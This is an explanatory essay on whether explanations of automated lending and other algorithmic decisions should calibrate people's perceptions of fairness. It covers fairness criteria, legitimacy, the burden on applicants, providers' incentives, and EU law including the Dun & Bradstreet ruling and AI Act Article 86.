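| Approve 45 from each group | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 100% / 67% |
| Approve 60 from each group | 60 / 60 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50% |

The first rule satisfies equality of opportunity and violates demographic parity, and the second does the reverse. The third satisfies both, but only because the lender approves 30 people in group B who would not repay. It refuses all 40 such people in group A, who could fairly complain that the lender treats similar people differently. Each rule is open to a principled objection, so it is unclear how fair people should think the lender is.

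People also disagree about what a lender may take into account. Deck and colleagues cite Reuben Binns's argument that treating any use of race or gender as unfair assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices rather than structural injustice. They give the example of tests used to predict success at college. Students with money can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A system that ignored group membership could therefore be less fair.

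One solution is to calibrate perceptions to a declared standard. A regulator might require lenders to satisfy equality of opportunity, and researchers would then test whether an explanation helps people tell which lenders do. That question has a correct answer even if the choice of standard is controversial. Researchers should also ask participants whether they accept the standard, so that someone can correctly report that a lender meets it and still object that group B gets half as many loans. But this approach gives a lot of power to whoever declares the standard. Lenders should not choose it, because they would pick one they already met.

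Another solution is to calibrate perceptions only to clear violations. If the lender approved all 60 people in group A who would repay but only 15 of the 30 in group B, it would violate both criteria and treat similar people differently. An explanation that left readers content with that lender would be bad by any of these standards. This approach avoids most of the disagreement, but it gives no guidance on the many systems that are fair by one criterion and unfair by another.

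A clearly fair system for comparison is easier to find if both groups repay at the same rate. A lender that approved exactly those who would repay would then satisfy both criteria and treat similar people alike. Researchers could start their experiments with such groups and study harder cases later.

Aiming only for high fairness ratings does not require choosing a standard of fairness. This makes the goal easier to measure, but only because the measurement does not include how the system treats people.

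### Judgments of fairness as part of legitimacy

Calibration treats some people's judgments as mistakes, and it isn't obvious that researchers are entitled to do this. Schoeffer and Kuehl observe that some researchers use people's perceptions to determine whether a system is fair, because fairness is a contested concept. Starke and colleagues describe calls for a more "human-centric" approach, in which considering people's perceptions helps make automated systems legitimate. On this view, the public has a right to reject a system even if it satisfies an expert's criterion for fairness.

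Legitimacy can mean that people accept an authority or that the authority deserves to be accepted. Perceptions largely determine whether people accept it. If they also determined whether it deserved acceptance, a lender could make an unfair system fair by rewriting its letters. Likewise, the bail system that law students judged would have been unfair when students read its actual rules and fair when they read a false explanation, although its decisions were the same.

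A more modest version of the objection, that informed judgments help to determine what is fair, is compatible with calibration. A woman who rates her lender highly because she does not know that it penalises women is mistaken about a fact. But if she knows and does not mind, she disagrees with the researchers about values, and they should not count her rating as an error.

Researchers could separate the two by asking for a second rating once people had seen how the lender treated each group and how many in each group would have repaid:

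misperception = rating after the letter − rating after the full record

Someone whose rating fell from 5.5 to 3.0 was 2.5 points too favourable by her own standard, while someone who stayed at 5.5 made no mistake. This measure doesn't require an official definition of fairness, so it also helps with the previous objection. But people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and researchers still have to decide what the full record includes. Showing the letter and the record to different people would remove the pressure to seem consistent, but would give only the group's average misperception.

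People's views matter more for some aspects of fairness than for others. Deck and colleagues list six components of a fair procedure identified by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. An auditor can measure accuracy without asking applicants what they think, but whether a procedure respects the values of the people it affects depends much more on what those people say. Even then, they can be wrong about the facts, like the students who felt they had some control over a decision the experimenter had already made.

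Researchers who rely on perceptions of fairness must also choose whose perceptions to count. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States, and nearly all the data came from Western democracies. A high average rating is weak evidence of legitimacy if it comes mostly from people whom the system treats well.

### The burden on decision subjects

Calibration seems to leave applicants with the lender's job of checking whether a system discriminates. Lenders have the records and expertise to find out, whereas an applicant has only one letter. Deck and colleagues emphasise that a system's developers decide what others learn about it, and that people with less power have to rely on this selection.

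The burden may also be uneven. Deck and colleagues cite research that treats differences in the quality of explanations as a form of unfairness in itself. Suppose a lender's explanations match its decisions 98% of the time for men but 80% for women. With equal numbers of each, the average is a respectable 89%, but women get less accurate information about a system that may be discriminating against them.

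Schoeffer and Kuehl agree that decision subjects should mostly not be responsible for checking systems. Their standard does not have to give them that responsibility, because it can be used to test explanations before any applicant sees one. Researchers or regulators would recruit participants, show them letters from fair and unfair systems, and reject the letters that left people unable to tell the difference.

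Testing explanations would be useful even if they failed. If a lender refused everyone from a postcode where mostly women lived, no truthful explanation of a single decision could expose the discrimination to readers who didn't know who lived there. A regulator who learned this from a test would know not to rely on applicants' complaints in place of an audit.

The danger is that governments and companies will treat them as a substitute anyway. Deck and colleagues warn of "humans-in-the-loophole", Binns's term for human reviewers whose presence legitimises whatever a model outputs. A lender could use applicants in the same way by citing a small number of complaints as proof that its system was fair. That inference is sound only if applicants could have noticed unfairness and had a practical way to complain.

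Calibrated perceptions do not give people a way to contest a decision or get a better one. A woman who correctly believes that her lender discriminates is not much better off if she cannot challenge the refusal. Deck, Schoemäcker and colleagues therefore list "perceived fairness" and "empowering fairness" as separate goals in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (2024). Explanations serve the first by improving or calibrating people's perceptions, and the second by giving them practical information for contesting a decision or getting a better one. A letter stating that the lender approves 40% of women and 80% of men could make the woman's perception much better calibrated, but she would also need to know where to appeal and by when.

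### The cost to fair systems

An honest explanation can make a fair system less popular. According to Deck and colleagues, Lee and colleagues identified a dual effect of explanations, which make a process more transparent but can also reveal features of a model that conflict with people's beliefs about fairness. For example, the language of hate speech varies with the group it targets, so detection software that allows for this can be both more accurate and fairer. But someone who learns only that the software treats groups differently might well object.

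If that person would withdraw the objection after learning why the software does this, the explanation has misled them by leaving out the reason. By the standard of calibration, this is a failure, so the case is not an argument against calibration. If the person understands the reason and still objects, the lower rating reflects a real disagreement. Hiding the feature would then raise the rating by keeping the person from expressing a view they are entitled to hold.

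Informative explanations still burden fair providers. In the appeals example, the share of refused applicants who object to a fair lender is 10% after the persuasive explanation and 15% after the informative one, so a lender that has done nothing wrong receives 50% more appeals. For the unfair lender, the share rises from 12% to 75%. Under the example's assumptions, switching to the informative explanation benefits applicants overall if more than about 2.6% of them have an unfair lender. The switch never benefits the fair lender directly. A fair lender that has to hire staff to handle the extra appeals may reasonably ask for help, such as a public certificate from a strict auditor.

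The drawback of calibration is more troubling when officials abandon a better automated procedure because they expect the public to reject it. But they can address this by publishing how the procedure compares with the decisions it would replace. If the comparison is as favourable as they believe, they do not need an empty explanation.

Schoeffer and Kuehl argue that whether to aim for positive perceptions should depend on the quality of the system, which is often hard to assess in advance. They do not oppose positive perceptions of fair systems. A lender that has passed a thorough audit can reasonably try to persuade applicants that it is fair, but it should use evidence that an unfair lender could not honestly offer. Otherwise, applicants would have no reason to believe it.

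### The influence of the outcome

In Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, failing a test lowered people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness more than twice as much as evidence of bias did. If people mostly judge a system by whether they got what they wanted, calibration may be impossible.

The difficulty does apply to the level condition, which requires high ratings for fair systems and low ratings for unfair ones. In that experiment, the predicted ratings were below the midpoint for workers who failed and above it for workers who passed, whether or not the error rates were biased. Treating a rating above the midpoint as "fair" would therefore have revealed the worker's result but nothing about bias.

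The gap condition fares better, because biased error rates lowered the ratings whether workers had passed or failed. So people can be influenced by their own result and still respond to evidence about how the system treats others. An explanation that widened this gap in ratings would be an improvement, even if people's own results still affected their ratings just as much.

Lenders or regulators could also give people the evidence earlier. If applicants see a lender's approval and repayment rates before applying, disappointment or relief at the decision cannot affect their first impression. The decision may still change their minds, but they will already have formed an informed opinion. No experiment described here has tested whether this helps.

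Perfect calibration is probably out of reach, but researchers can still use the standard to choose the better of two explanations. They would have more reason to abandon it if no explanation changed the gap between perceived and actual fairness, but the existing experiments are too few to establish that.

### What providers gain from positive perceptions

The organisations that write explanations have little reason to want calibrated perceptions. Deck and colleagues note that companies often use explanations to justify their models' decisions, to comply with the law and gain people's trust and acceptance. John-Mathews found that testing explanations on users can favour the one that attracts the least criticism. Several models may also be equally acceptable for the same task yet produce different explanations, and Deck and colleagues cite research suggesting that designers could exploit this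 to hide fairness problems.

Under the invented ratings used earlier to define calibration, both lenders have an incentive to keep the empty explanation, A. The unfair lender would lose 2.7 points by switching to the best explanation, B, and even the fair lender would lose 0.1.

B widens a fair lender's lead over its rival from 0.2 points to 2.8, but the lender would gain from this only if people compared lenders. Consumer groups and journalists might do so, but a refused applicant usually sees only one letter. Competition therefore will not reliably produce calibrated explanations.

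This objection is about providers' motives and does not show that calibration is the wrong goal. Manufacturers have a similar interest in keeping quiet about defects, which is a reason for safety rules. The objection does mean that someone other than the provider has to set the requirements for explanations and check that providers meet them.

### What the law requires

European law already sets some requirements. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to meaningful information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed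 the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information. The court enforcing this decision then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet needed to do.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. A sensitivity explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. According to the commentary, the Court tied the right to this information to people's separate rights to state their view and contest the decision.

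The aim is therefore to enable people to contest a decision, not to make them satisfied with it. A company could not defend an empty explanation by showing that customers liked it. The words "actually applied" also rule out false reasons, and a lender that used an applicant's sex could not omit it when describing the data it used. But the duty concerns one person's data, so the lender that refused everyone from one postcode could meet it by explaining how it used the postcode, without revealing that it approved women at half the rate of men.

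The ruling also deals with trade secrets, which companies might otherwise use as an excuse to withhold information. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court, which has more power than the applicant, can therefore examine the evidence, but only once there is a dispute.

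The AI Act's *Article 86* creates a further right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using certain high-risk AI systems. People can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the decision with a system's help.

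Article 86 doesn't mention satisfaction or contesting. But only people who think a decision has harmed them can use it, so its purpose is hardly to reassure customers in general. An accurate explanation of a decision's main elements would give people who use the article something to challenge.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has a starting date of 2 August 2026, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept as the AI Act's general date of application. The same regulation postponed the main obligations for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86, but it does postpone most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right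 depends on that classification. A refused applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could therefore face an argument about whether the lender's system legally counted as high-risk.

The GDPR could also change. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

Neither the Court's ruling nor Article 86 requires a company to find out what people believe after reading its explanation. A lender could send accurate letters for years without learning that most of the women it treated unfairly thought its decisions were fair. Regulators could check for this by testing a lender's standard letters on readers, alongside versions written for a system known to discriminate.
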